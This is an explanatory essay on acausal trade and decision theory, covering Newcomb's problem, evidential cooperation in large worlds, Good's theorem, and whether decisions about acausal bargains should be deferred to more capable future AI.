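# Whether mature AI judgment on acausal questions will be trustworthy

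## Acausal trade and the case for leaving it to later AI

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, observe each other or have any other causal contact. Each acts on its prediction of the other's choice, or on a correlation between that choice and its own. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. It matters mainly for advanced civilisations and the AI systems they may build, which might control enough resources to have something to offer. Some people who take the idea seriously want humans to leave it alone until AI can reason about decision theory and bargaining better than humans can. Whether that later reasoning would deserve trust depends on what it would have to get right, and the disputes about this begin with two small puzzles.

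### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it. In the problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

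The payoff table in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows the argument for taking both boxes, which is that they hold exactly $1,000 more than one box whichever prediction the predictor made. The odds, however, favour taking one box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000, and an agent who takes both can expect $11,000.

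Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act that causes the best expected results. Taking the transparent box cannot empty the opaque one, so the agent takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that is the best evidence of good results. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the agent leaves the transparent one. Causal theorists concede that one-boxers end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that a rational person would beforehand cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though the act would still be a mistake.

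Any decision in which a choice is evidence about something it does not cause is a Newcomb-like problem. Predictors of this quality are rare, but copies are easy to make if the agent is a computer program. In the twin prisoner's dilemma an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself, with no communication. The version in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note on language models, has these payoffs, with the agent's points before the copy's:

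| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | +1 / +1 | −1 / +2 |
| **Agent defects** | +2 / −1 | 0 / 0 |

Cooperating takes one point from the player and gives the copy two. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting earns one point more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, and both get nothing. An evidential reasoner expects the copy to make the same choice, so it expects to gain one point by cooperating and nothing by defecting, and it cooperates. The copy need not be exact. If the other player makes the same choice with probability p, the expected score is 2p − 1 for cooperating and 2 − 2p for defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates whenever p exceeds three quarters.

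Yudkowsky and Soares also reach cooperation, but through functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Two copies compute the same function, much as two calculators compute the same sum, so an agent that imagines itself defecting must imagine its twin defecting too. A good predictor also has an accurate model of the function, so the agent takes one box. Wei Dai proposed a close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). According to the Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an updateless agent follows the mapping from observations to actions that does best across all possible histories of the world. It also takes one box and cooperates with its twin.

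EDT and FDT disagree when a correlation does not come from shared reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at 1,000 and survival at 1,000,000. On the simple reading of EDT, the agent abstains because smoking would be evidence of a fatal cancer. Under FDT, the agent smokes because the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that the craving is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds none. The dispute matters for acausal trade because it is unclear whether the choices of two distant civilisations are linked by shared reasoning, more like the outputs of two calculators, or without it, more like a smoker's choice and the lesion.

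### A bargain between civilisations that never meet

Suppose two civilisations can never exchange signals. One cares about the variety of living species and the other about music, and each cares about its goal in both regions. Each has 100 units of resources. Returns diminish within a region, so spending x units there on either goal yields √x in value. If each civilisation spends everything on its own goal, each gets a value of 10. If both split their resources evenly between the two goals, each goal receives 50 units in both regions, and each civilisation gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1. But if one spends all 100 units on its own goal while the other splits, it gets √100 + √50, or about 17.1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither civilisation can propose or enforce a deal.

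Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an idea Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, is the policy of promoting the values of distant agents who reason like you, because your choice is evidence about theirs. A causal reasoner would instead keep all its resources for its own values. Treutlein (2023) gives two premises for ECL in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The first is that the universe is probably vast or infinite, so it probably contains civilisations whose reasoning resembles humanity's closely enough for human choices to be evidence about theirs. The second is that some of those civilisations have different goals from ours, which makes gains from trade possible.

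Some writers reserve "acausal trade" for a more explicit exchange, in which each party models the other, often by simulating it, and helps on condition that the other helps in return. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, an FAQ on ECL. Oesterheld suggested that cooperation through correlation could count as a special case of acausal trade, and the broad sense of the term covers both.

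Before giving up any resources, an AI would have to settle which decision theory to follow, who its partners are, how strongly its choice correlates with theirs, and how to split the gains.

The choice of decision theory comes first because CDT, at least on the usual reading, gives no reason to trade at all. But MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that the stakes are far higher if EDT is true, since one choice then bears on a great many correlated choices, so even a modest credence in EDT should push an agent to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues relay this argument but concede that it would be a poor reason for someone almost certain of CDT, who would be staking everything on a view they find absurd. They also cite a 2022 argument by Sylvester Kollin that even FDT, a rival to CDT, may not support cooperation as broad as its proponents want.

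The FAQ's short answer is that the partners are some subset of the evolved civilisations and artificial superintelligences that exist anywhere. This subset is hard to find because acausal influence can run in only one direction. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. Nguyen and colleagues think Alice should help Charlie, because if she follows the rule "help whoever's choice is evidence about mine", that is evidence that Bob follows it too, and Bob would follow it by helping Alice.

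Whether acausal trade is worthwhile depends on how strongly the agents' decisions are correlated. Your decision to cooperate is also evidence that agents who share your values will cooperate, and when they do, they spend resources on goals you do not care about. In Treutlein's model, a compromise benefits you only if the expected gain from agents with other values outweighs that loss, with each side weighted by how common you believe those agents are. With square-root returns, as in the example above, the best symmetrical bargain raises a civilisation's expected value by 41% if it believes that half the relevant agents have the other goal. If it believes that a quarter do, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is well under 1%. The gain shrinks more slowly where returns diminish faster, as they do on a logarithmic curve.

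Treutlein uses the same weights to account for doubts about whether other agents are similar enough, and those doubts may be serious. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that an agent's decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share its values than with anyone else's. Cooperating would then mostly be evidence that agents with the same values are also giving things up. A commenter under the FAQ suggested that if two agents are alike except that only one reasons about ECL, that reasoning may break the correlation it relies on.

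Treutlein treats the split of gains as a bargaining problem and suggests that the parties might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get with no deal. But nobody negotiates in ECL, so it is unclear what "no deal" means. It might mean that each party pursues its own values, or that each does whatever most improves its bargaining position. On the second reading, the solution can leave a party worse off than if nobody had cooperated. A subgroup of traders may also do better by leaving the general compromise. Nguyen and colleagues hope that agents can avoid much of this trouble by all making the same abstract commitment to benefit the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. One commenter called this a huge crux and found it possible but unconvincing.

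### The argument for waiting

An AI could give away a great deal by answering any of these questions wrongly. Deferral is the policy of leaving decisions about acausal trade to later, more capable AI reasoning, and Wei Dai argued for it in a 2024 comment on the FAQ. Nguyen and colleagues had urged people to work now on raising the chance that future AI systems will engage in ECL, and Dai asked how they could do that. The obvious method is to give the systems a decision theory that favours ECL, but Dai saw too many open problems, and too little progress on them, to trust any theory that humans could specify in time. Dai wrote that it would be better to aim first for philosophical competence in AI, and to let the AI work out decision theory with "its own superior intellect" before it made such important choices.

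Philosophical competence here means the ability and disposition to reason well about questions with no agreed method of solution. Dai's proposal therefore requires developing that competence as well as waiting. A comment in the thread *Wei Dai's Shortform* gives a reason to hold back in the meantime. According to the comment, the strongest conclusion of careful philosophy so far is that people are still very far from knowing what decision theory and values consist of, so the priority is to preserve "normative option value", the freedom to act on better answers when they come.

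Chi Nguyen replied to Dai's comment on the FAQ, agreeing with much of it and admitting to not being excited about the existing ideas for intervening. The FAQ also recommends leaving the details of ECL to the future. The remaining issue between them is path-dependence, the possibility that the conclusions AI eventually reaches depend on where it started. Nguyen and colleagues describe three futures in which the chance to act has passed: people build a misaligned AI; the humans in charge of an obedient AI do not want it to consider ECL; or developers give an AI the right values but leave it prone to grave reasoning errors on such an unfamiliar subject. They add that early work matters most if views on decision theory do not converge, so that what people do this decade changes what later minds conclude.

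The case for deferral, in full, needs four premises:

1. The choice can wait, and nothing that happens in the meantime closes off the good options.
2. Later AI reasoning about acausal trade will be better than present human reasoning.
3. Someone can tell when it has become better.
4. The AI will act on the better reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues question the claim that the choice can wait, partly because an agent's acausal influence may decline over time, which would favour early commitments. Better reasoning is hard to recognise when no one will ever see how a bargain with an unreachable partner turned out. An AI might also reach a sound conclusion but be unable to act on it, for example in a future where its owners forbid the subject.

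The case for leaving acausal trade to later AI depends mostly on the claim that later reasoning will be better, which could be false if later AI lacks the competence. In a 2026 interview, Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the leading systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, an AI could look like a far better judge than any human because of its record in those fields, and still bargain badly with strangers.

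A capable reasoner can also inherit an error and build on it. Training can shift a model's philosophical leanings. For example, training on twin prisoner's dilemmas made Kimi K2.6, a language model, 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory (CDT) correct. An AI that started out convinced of CDT could conclude by valid steps that distant civilisations offer it nothing, and further thought along the same lines would give it no reason to reconsider.

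The remaining danger is that AIs will confidently agree on a wrong answer. People who would hesitate to act on one AI's advice may act when a hundred agree, even if all hundred share a flaw. Acausal trade is especially vulnerable to this because the trading partners are assumed to reason alike. If their reasoning is flawed, they may all accept the same bad bargain, and none would be in a position to notice.

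## When waiting for a better judge pays

Suppose some people are deciding whether to accept an acausal deal. If they accept, they gain 10 if the deal is sound and lose 10 if it is not, and they think there is a 0.6 probability that it is sound. Accepting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and refusing has a value of 0. They could also leave the decision to a later AI, which will accept the deal if it judges the deal sound and refuse otherwise.

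The value of deferring depends on the judge's accuracy, a, which is its chance of reaching the right verdict whether or not the deal is sound. The people gain 10 if the deal is sound and the judge accepts it, which has probability 0.6a. They lose 10 if the deal is unsound and the judge accepts it, which has probability 0.4(1 − a). Deferring is worth 10a − 4, and it beats accepting now only if a is above 0.6.

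The threshold equals the credence because accepting now amounts to judging the deal sound, with a 0.6 chance of being right. Waiting helps only if the judge is more likely than that to be right.

Nobody knows a in advance, however. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the later AI reasons well and is right 95% of the time, and a 30% chance that it is systematically wrong and right only 30% of the time. Its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.755, and deferring is worth 3.55. If the people's credence in the deal rises to 0.8, accepting now is worth 6 and deferring is worth 10a − 2, or 5.55. They should then not wait, even though the later AI's expected accuracy is the same as before.

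| Credence that the deal is sound | Accept now | Defer to the uncertain judge | Defer to a perfect judge | Chance of a sound judge needed for deferring to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 3.55 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5.55 | 8 | 77% |

These calculations assume that the people's credences are well calibrated. If they are overconfident, so that deals they rate at 0.8 are sound only 60% of the time, they will turn down a judge who would have helped them. Wei Dai's argument for deferral draws on this kind of doubt. If humans understand decision theory as poorly as Dai thinks, a well-calibrated credence would be near one half, where a judge needs the least accuracy to be worth waiting for.

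### Good's theorem on free evidence

The loss of 0.45 from waiting for more information may seem odd, because the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) reconstructs the proof and traces the idea to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

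In Good's setting an agent chooses among several acts, unsure which of several hypotheses is true, and can first run a free experiment. Let V(act, result) be the probability of an experimental result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. The two options are then worth:

- Choosing now: the maximum over acts of the sum over results of V(act, result).
- Choosing after the experiment: the sum over results of the maximum over acts of V(act, result).

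An agent who chooses now must pick one act for all the possible results, while an agent who waits can pick the best act for each. The agent who waits can expect to do at least as well, because they could pick the same act every time. The gain is zero if one act is best for every result, and positive otherwise. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state, which can do at least as well as one that must apply a single regime nationwide.

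The theorem covers people who hear the evidence and still decide for themselves, so it does not contradict the table. Suppose the people with credence 0.8 only ask the judge for advice. A verdict of "sound" raises their credence to about 0.92, and a verdict of "unsound" lowers it to about 0.56. They accept the deal either way and still expect 6, so the advice neither helps nor harms them. They lose 0.45 only if they bind themselves to obey the verdict. At a credence of 0.6, a verdict of "unsound" lowers their credence to about 0.33, so they refuse the deal, and taking advice is worth exactly as much as handing over the decision.

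Dai's proposal to defer on acausal trade is closer to handing over the decision. Even if humans kept a veto, they could use it well only by weighing the judge's verdict against their own opinion, which requires an estimate of how reliable the judge is.

Good's theorem also has conditions, which Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The evidence must be free, and gathering it must not change the situation. Skyrms's example is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, so it is already used when he needs it. The agent must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. For example, she should not expect to gain from an experiment if her captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her believe the opposite of the result.

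### Trusting a future opinion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned the requirement to trust one's later beliefs into a general principle, called reflection, in "Belief and the Will" (1984). Under this principle, an agent's current credence in a claim, supposing that her future credence in it will be r, should be r. For example, if she is certain that tomorrow she will be 90% confident that a bridge is safe, she should be 90% confident today.

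A betting argument supports the principle. If an agent violates it, a bookmaker who knows no more than she does can offer her bets today and tomorrow that together guarantee her a loss. Skyrms also shows that Good's theorem still holds if the agent satisfies reflection, even when nobody can state what she will learn as a definite piece of evidence. For example, she could change her mind through thought alone. This extension matters for acausal trade, since later AI would probably settle questions about it by argument rather than experiment.

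But following the reflection principle is unreasonable if the agent expects her judgment to fail. Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will make him stop believing the rocks are dangerous. Even supposing that he will soon think them safe, he should still think them dangerous now, so he has himself tied to the mast. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled this story, and Spohn (2023) says it is now well known that the principle holds only under restrictions.

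The restriction applies to deferring to a future AI. If people expect its argument for some acausal bargain to persuade them, that is a reason to believe the conclusion now only if they expect the persuasion to track the truth, since bad arguments can also be persuasive.

### When to hand over the decision

Reflection can also apply to another mind, so that someone who learns an expert's opinions should adopt them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues explain in *Deference Done Better* (2021) why this fails for modest experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to trust. Suppose an expert is only 70% sure that it is the expert. Someone who learns that it is the expert becomes 100% sure of that, and so cannot also adopt its 70%. A competent judge of decision theory would presumably be modest in this way, so this principle is of little use here.

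A common repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would hold if it learned that it was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this permits deference to an anti-expert. Suppose exactly one of A and B is true, and the "expert" always gives the true one 20% credence. Learning that it was the expert would tell it which one is true, so its corrected opinions would be perfect. But its actual opinions always favor the false one, so anyone who let it place their bets would be sure to lose.

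They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to let it make any decision for you based on its own opinions. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity and any threshold t, if you learned that the expert's estimate was at least t, your own estimate would be at least t too. It follows that the same holds for estimates of at most t.

Total trust allows for modesty, meaning that the expert can be unsure of itself. Suppose you are evenly split between A and B, and the expert has 90% credence in A if A is true and 80% credence in B if B is true. The expert is closer to the truth than you are in both cases, so you should let it decide.

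The uncertain judge in the table does not meet this standard. If it always reports 95% confidence in its verdict, people who begin at 0.6 and hear "sound" should move only to about 0.82, because the judge might be systematically wrong. With equal stakes, the gap between 0.82 and 0.95 doesn't change the decision, since both favour accepting.

Now suppose that an unsound deal would lose 100 instead of 10. A judge with 95% confidence would accept the deal, expecting to gain 4.5, while people with 82% confidence would expect to lose about 9.6. Handing over this decision in advance has an expected value of −5.27, compared with zero for refusing the deal. The judge would need an accuracy of about 87%, not 60%, for deferring to be better than refusing. An acausal bargain that could commit a large share of a civilisation's resources might well have similarly lopsided stakes.

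What the judge is estimating also matters. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which a person trusts an expert about the probability of every proposition and still should not let the expert decide whether to take a gamble. The gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possibilities is true. The expert will take it whatever the expert's opinions turn out to be, but the person expects the gamble to lose 0.26. Similarly, an AI could be trustworthy on each yes-or-no question about acausal trade and still misjudge how much to give up.

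Dorst and colleagues prove that you totally trust an expert on some quantity exactly when you expect its estimate to be more accurate than yours by every reasonable measure of accuracy. The Brier score, one such measure, penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. Expecting an expert to have a better Brier score than you on propositions does not imply even the weaker forms of deference. The result therefore depends on accepting many measures as reasonable, and some philosophers hold that only the Brier score is. In practice, a high average score on one test would not by itself justify handing over every decision in a field.

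### When learning more makes a choice worse

Good's theorem assumes a particular kind of decision theory, which is awkward if decision theory is among the questions the judge is supposed to settle. Skyrms shows this with a variation on Newcomb's problem. The experimenter offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictor has taken the offer into account. An evidential reasoner who has seen the contents will take both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence about what is inside. Looking would therefore be strong evidence that the box is empty, so she refuses to look.

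She would even pay to avoid it. In a version from Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), the experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1, and an evidential reasoner pays. Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT, but they do not consider this their strongest case against it. Paying the dollar stops the agent's later self from making a choice that she now considers worse.

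A causal reasoner accepts the free look, and Skyrms proves that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory provided that the evidence is free and only informs the agent about the state of the world. But a causal reasoner can still expect to do worse by looking when a predictor is involved. In the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent can look through a window to see whether it is raining before she chooses a black or a white box. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. Otherwise the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. She thinks both predictions are equally likely. If she does not look, she takes the white box and expects $1. If she looks, she will become convinced that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which, before looking, she expects to be worth only 50 cents.

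These cases have a counterpart in acausal trade. An evidential reasoner who knew what her twin had chosen would defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because her choice would no longer give her evidence about the twin's. A later AI that had worked out what distant civilisations do, perhaps by simulating them, might likewise have no reason left to cooperate with them. People who lean towards EDT could then regret having waited, while people who lean towards CDT would see no loss because they expected nothing from the trade.

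Whether to wait thus depends partly on the disputed theory. The disagreement is limited, though, because the harm comes from learning about the partners' choices. An evidential reasoner can still welcome a better understanding of decision theory, or a check on whether a proposed bargain is coherent, if these reveal nothing about what the partners have done. It may be hard to get such help without also learning about the partners, since an AI able to settle the theory might also be very good at predicting other agents.

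Ahmed and Salow give two counterexamples to the theorem that involve no predictors. In one, an agent may glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. The glance tells her the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, which is false. Wherever the hand is, she becomes two-thirds confident in the wrong answer. Suppose someone sells bets on "odd" and on "even" for 60 cents each, paying $1 to the winner. She buys neither if she doesn't look, but if she looks, she always buys the losing one.

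Good's proof fails here because it assumes that the possible lessons exclude one another, as the results of a well-defined experiment do. The lessons from the clock overlap, and the agent cannot tell exactly which one she has received. Ahmed and Salow argue that, with suitable prices, she can bet wrongly even if a glance makes her most confident in the middle position, provided she gives each neighbouring position more than a quarter of her credence. They claim only that perception might work this way, which is enough to show that the theorem is not obvious. People could be in a similar situation with a future AI if they had only a vague idea of what it had concluded.

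Their other counterexample involves risk aversion. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Standard expected utility theory forbids this combination, known as the Allais preferences, but some decision theorists permit it. Suppose someone with these preferences can learn for free whether the draw falls in the 89% region, where the two options in each pair pay the same. If it does not, both choices reduce to one between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She must then be willing to go against at least one of her original preferences, so in at least one of the two cases she would rather not learn.

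Ahmed and Salow replace "look before you leap" with a principle they call Conditionality, which is to make your act depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so freely. You can do this without learning the answer. For example, a gambler could program a computer to bet according to a fact that the computer detects but the gambler never learns. Deferral is meant to do something similar, by making an action depend on whether a bargain is sound even if no human ever understands why. It succeeds only to the extent that the AI's choice depends on the true answer.

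### Deals that exist only under uncertainty

Even a perfect judge may come too late to make some deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) questions the common advice to put off lasting commitments until after an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress. It argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. Insurance is the simplest example. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy agreed before lightning strikes the house, but not from one agreed afterward.

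Suppose two rival powers each have an even chance of winning all 100 units of resources, and each values x units at √x. Without a deal, each expects 0.5 × √100 = 5. If they agree now to split the resources equally, each gets √50, or about 7.1. Once one side has won, sharing would lower its value from 10 to 7.1, so it has no self-interested reason to agree. A perfect judge could then confirm that the deal would have been good for both, but it would be too late to make it.

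Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the paper, applies the same reasoning to uncertainty about how rich society will become and which moral views are correct. Someone who cares much more about having resources if a particular moral view is true could trade for more influence in that case. AI might later serve as the trusted arbiter of whether the view is true. A similar contract could conceivably direct more resources to acausal cooperation if EDT turns out to be right. It would capture the early gains, but it would depend on the later verdict as much as ordinary deferral does.

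Something similar may happen between civilisations. In Treutlein's model, a civilisation gains less from compromise the more common it believes its own values to be, so one that found a bargain attractive before it knew how common its values were could stop wanting it after finding out.

Forethought does not conclude that people should rush, because early deals would let them commit to enormously consequential terms before they are wise enough to judge them. The summary therefore proposes requiring proof that the parties understand the terms, capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, and cancelling deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made. A commenter raises a more basic doubt, noting that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they no longer needed the other side. Acausal trade has no courts or treaties, so an early commitment would be worth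 only as much as the party's ability to bind itself.

Waiting will often shrink a deal without destroying it. If a fraction f of the original deal survives the wait, the people with credence 0.6 should defer to the uncertain judge only if 3.55f is greater than 2, so at least 56% must survive. For a perfect judge, a third is enough. If the whole gain depends on uncertainty, f is zero, and they should not defer however accurate the judge is.

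### What "better" has to mean

When little is lost by waiting and the deal will still be available, a later AI is worth waiting for only if it would be more accurate than present humans about acausal trade in particular, and by a wide enough margin for the stakes. Greater general intelligence would not be enough. As Dorst and colleagues point out, most experts deserve trust only on certain questions. People defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas.

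People also need good reason to believe that the judge is more accurate. In the original example, the judge's accuracy is either 0.95 or 0.3, but people cannot tell which, so they have to treat it as 0.755. If the people with credence 0.8 could find out which kind of judge they had, they would defer to the good one, which is worth 7.5, and accept the deal themselves if they had the bad one, which is worth 6. Their expected value would be 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.05, compared with 5.55 for deferring without knowing and 6 for accepting now. The whole improvement comes from being able to recognise a good judge, not from any change in the judge's accuracy. To recognise one, people would need either test questions with known answers or some other sign of good reasoning that a systematically mistaken judge would lack.

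## Why decision theories cannot be checked against results

People could test whether a later AI understands acausal trade by checking whether it favours the right decision theory. It seems they could learn which theory is right just by putting followers of each in the same situation and seeing who does best. Newcomb's problem is simple enough to try this on paper.

### Two readings of the same winnings

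Suppose 2,000 people face Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the transparent box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the opaque one. Half take only the opaque box and half take both. The predictor is right about 99% of each group.

| | 1,000 people take one box | 1,000 people take both |
|---|---|---|
| **Opaque box full** | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| **Opaque box empty** | 10 people get nothing | 990 people get $1,000 |
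| **Average** | $990,000 | $11,000 |

An evidential reasoner compares the averages, which are the values she puts on the two choices.

A causal reasoner compares people in the same row, because the predictor settled her row before she chose. In either row, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

Both reasoners accept every number in the table and would have predicted it, and a larger experiment would give the same results. The theories predict the same outcomes but disagree about which comparison should guide a choice, so no observation can favor one over the other.

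Judging a choice by who ends up richer therefore already assumes EDT's standard, which compares the average results of people who chose differently. CDT instead compares what each person received with what they would have received by choosing differently, with the contents of the boxes unchanged. Judging by averages also causes trouble in the smoking lesion problem, where people who abstain do better on average than people who smoke, although abstaining protects nobody. Anyone who takes one box purely because one-boxers are richer should abstain too, or explain why the two cases differ.

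The deadlock over Newcomb's problem would remain even with a realistic predictor. EDT recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, and the statistician Radford Neal argues that an experimenter could achieve this today by using ordinary statistical patterns in people's characteristics and histories. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) hopes that anyone who pictures such an experiment in detail will see that taking both boxes is correct. This support for two-boxing is still a judgment about the described case, and Neal does not suggest that running the experiment would settle the matter.

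Neal makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he thinks would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. The participant then couldn't tell whether she was real or simulated. If she thinks the two equally likely and cares about what the real participant receives, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill it, an expected gain of $500,000. Taking both has a 50% chance of yielding an extra $1,000. CDT then recommends taking one box as well. So even people who accept CDT need to know how a prediction is made before they can say what the theory recommends.

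### Every measure favours some theory

Caspar Oesterheld, who introduced ECL, has argued that no agreed metric exists for comparing decision theories, even on a single problem. He suspects that finding one is about as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible metric corresponds fairly directly to a plausible theory. Attempts to supply a metric support his view.

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene wants decision theorists to work like pharmacists, who judge a drug by its effects. He points out that an experimenter must first decide what to vary. What the experimenter varies matters even more in a second version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses.

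| What the experimenter varies | Best choice, opaque box | Best choice, contents visible |
|---|---|---|
| The act, with the prediction held fixed | Take both | Take both |
| The act, with the prediction left free to match it | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's whole decision theory | Take one | Take one |

CDT corresponds to the top row and EDT to the middle one. Greene argues for the bottom row, where the successful agents follow a theory on which they leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see the million. The predictor rewards people who would do that, so causal and evidential reasoners both tend to end up poor. Greene takes this as a reason to tie rationality more closely to success, but we cannot establish that theories are the right thing to vary by running an experiment that varies them.

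The most recent proposal, Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), makes this dependence explicit. It compares decision theories by the average result if a policy-maker instilled each one in a whole population. In Newcomb's problem, CDT does better than EDT if following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001.

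The winner thus depends on what the predictor can detect. If she uses only age, sex and education, teaching people CDT will not change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT wins. If she can detect the effects of a person's decision theory in their eye movements or brain activity, Δ is almost certainly above 0.001 and EDT wins. A causal theorist could accept both results. She already grants that predictable one-boxers end up richer, and Sjölander's measure determines which theory to teach, which is a separate question from what a person already facing the boxes should do.

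Causal theorists can propose their own measure. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer named Chloe concludes that the sign of rationality is the wealth people create in the long run, rather than the wealth they have. Two-boxers end up with less money than one-boxers, but each has $1,000 more than she would have had if she had left the transparent box.

### The case for counting winnings

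Causal theorists answer "Why ain'cha rich?" by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality. David Lewis, who gave this answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), also explained why it is hard to construct a case that rewards choices that are irrational according to evidential decision theory (EDT). If a predictor convincingly announces an advance reward for a choice, EDT will then recommend that choice.

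Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. They imagine a predictor who pays only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's problem is different because its predictor cares only about what people will do, not how they decide, so anyone can win the million by predictably taking one box. Calling the winners irrational assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

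The best argument for one-boxing relies on what agents would bind themselves to do, not on average winnings. Before the predictor makes her prediction, a causal reasoner would accept an offer to bind herself to one-boxing, because it would cause the predictor to fill the box. She would reject an offer to bind herself to abstain in the smoking lesion problem, because abstaining would not cause her to live longer. By its own standards, then, CDT recommends being the kind of agent who violates it in Newcomb's problem. This counts against CDT, since a theory of rational choice that agents have reason to escape looks defective. Causal theorists again answer that a good disposition can lead to a mistaken act. The dispute is then about whether to assess acts or dispositions, and the amount of money people win does not settle that.

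*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) argues that CDT can lose money in a more awkward way. Suppose a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a customer may buy at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the customer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal reasoner thinks at least one box has an even or better chance of containing $3, and pays $1 for a box he values at $1.50 or more. But the box a customer buys contains $3 only a quarter of the time, so buyers lose 25 cents on average.

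Lewis's reply is weaker here, because the causal reasoner could have kept her dollar by walking away. She can still object that averaging over buyers repeats the evidential comparison, and that a buyer who finds her box empty would have profited from the other one. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their scenario to a series of offers that guarantee a causal reasoner a loss, so the objection about averages no longer applies. A defender can still appeal to time-slice rationality, the view that a person at one time has no duty to act so that she and her earlier self avoid a joint loss.

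Evidential reasoners also waste money in some cases. Isaacs and Levinstein describe one who pays a dollar to avoid seeing inside the box, and they argue that this case exposes a flaw in the "Why ain'cha rich?" defence of EDT. Each side can therefore produce cases in which the other wastes money, and people have to judge which cases matter most.

### Winning in general

The trouble extends beyond Newcomb's problem. In *Winning isn't enough*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) consider several things people might mean when they say a way of reasoning performs well, and find that none of them gives much guidance.

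One standard for judging a decision theory is whether it avoids strategies that are certain to do worse than some alternative. This requirement is sensible, but a great many sets of beliefs and decision rules satisfy it. Another standard is long-run performance, as when a learning algorithm tries several strategies and keeps the ones that work. For this, the learner must be able to observe outcomes and have many chances to recover from mistakes. A civilisation that commits resources to an acausal bargain never observes what its partners did, and it may be unable to take the commitment back.

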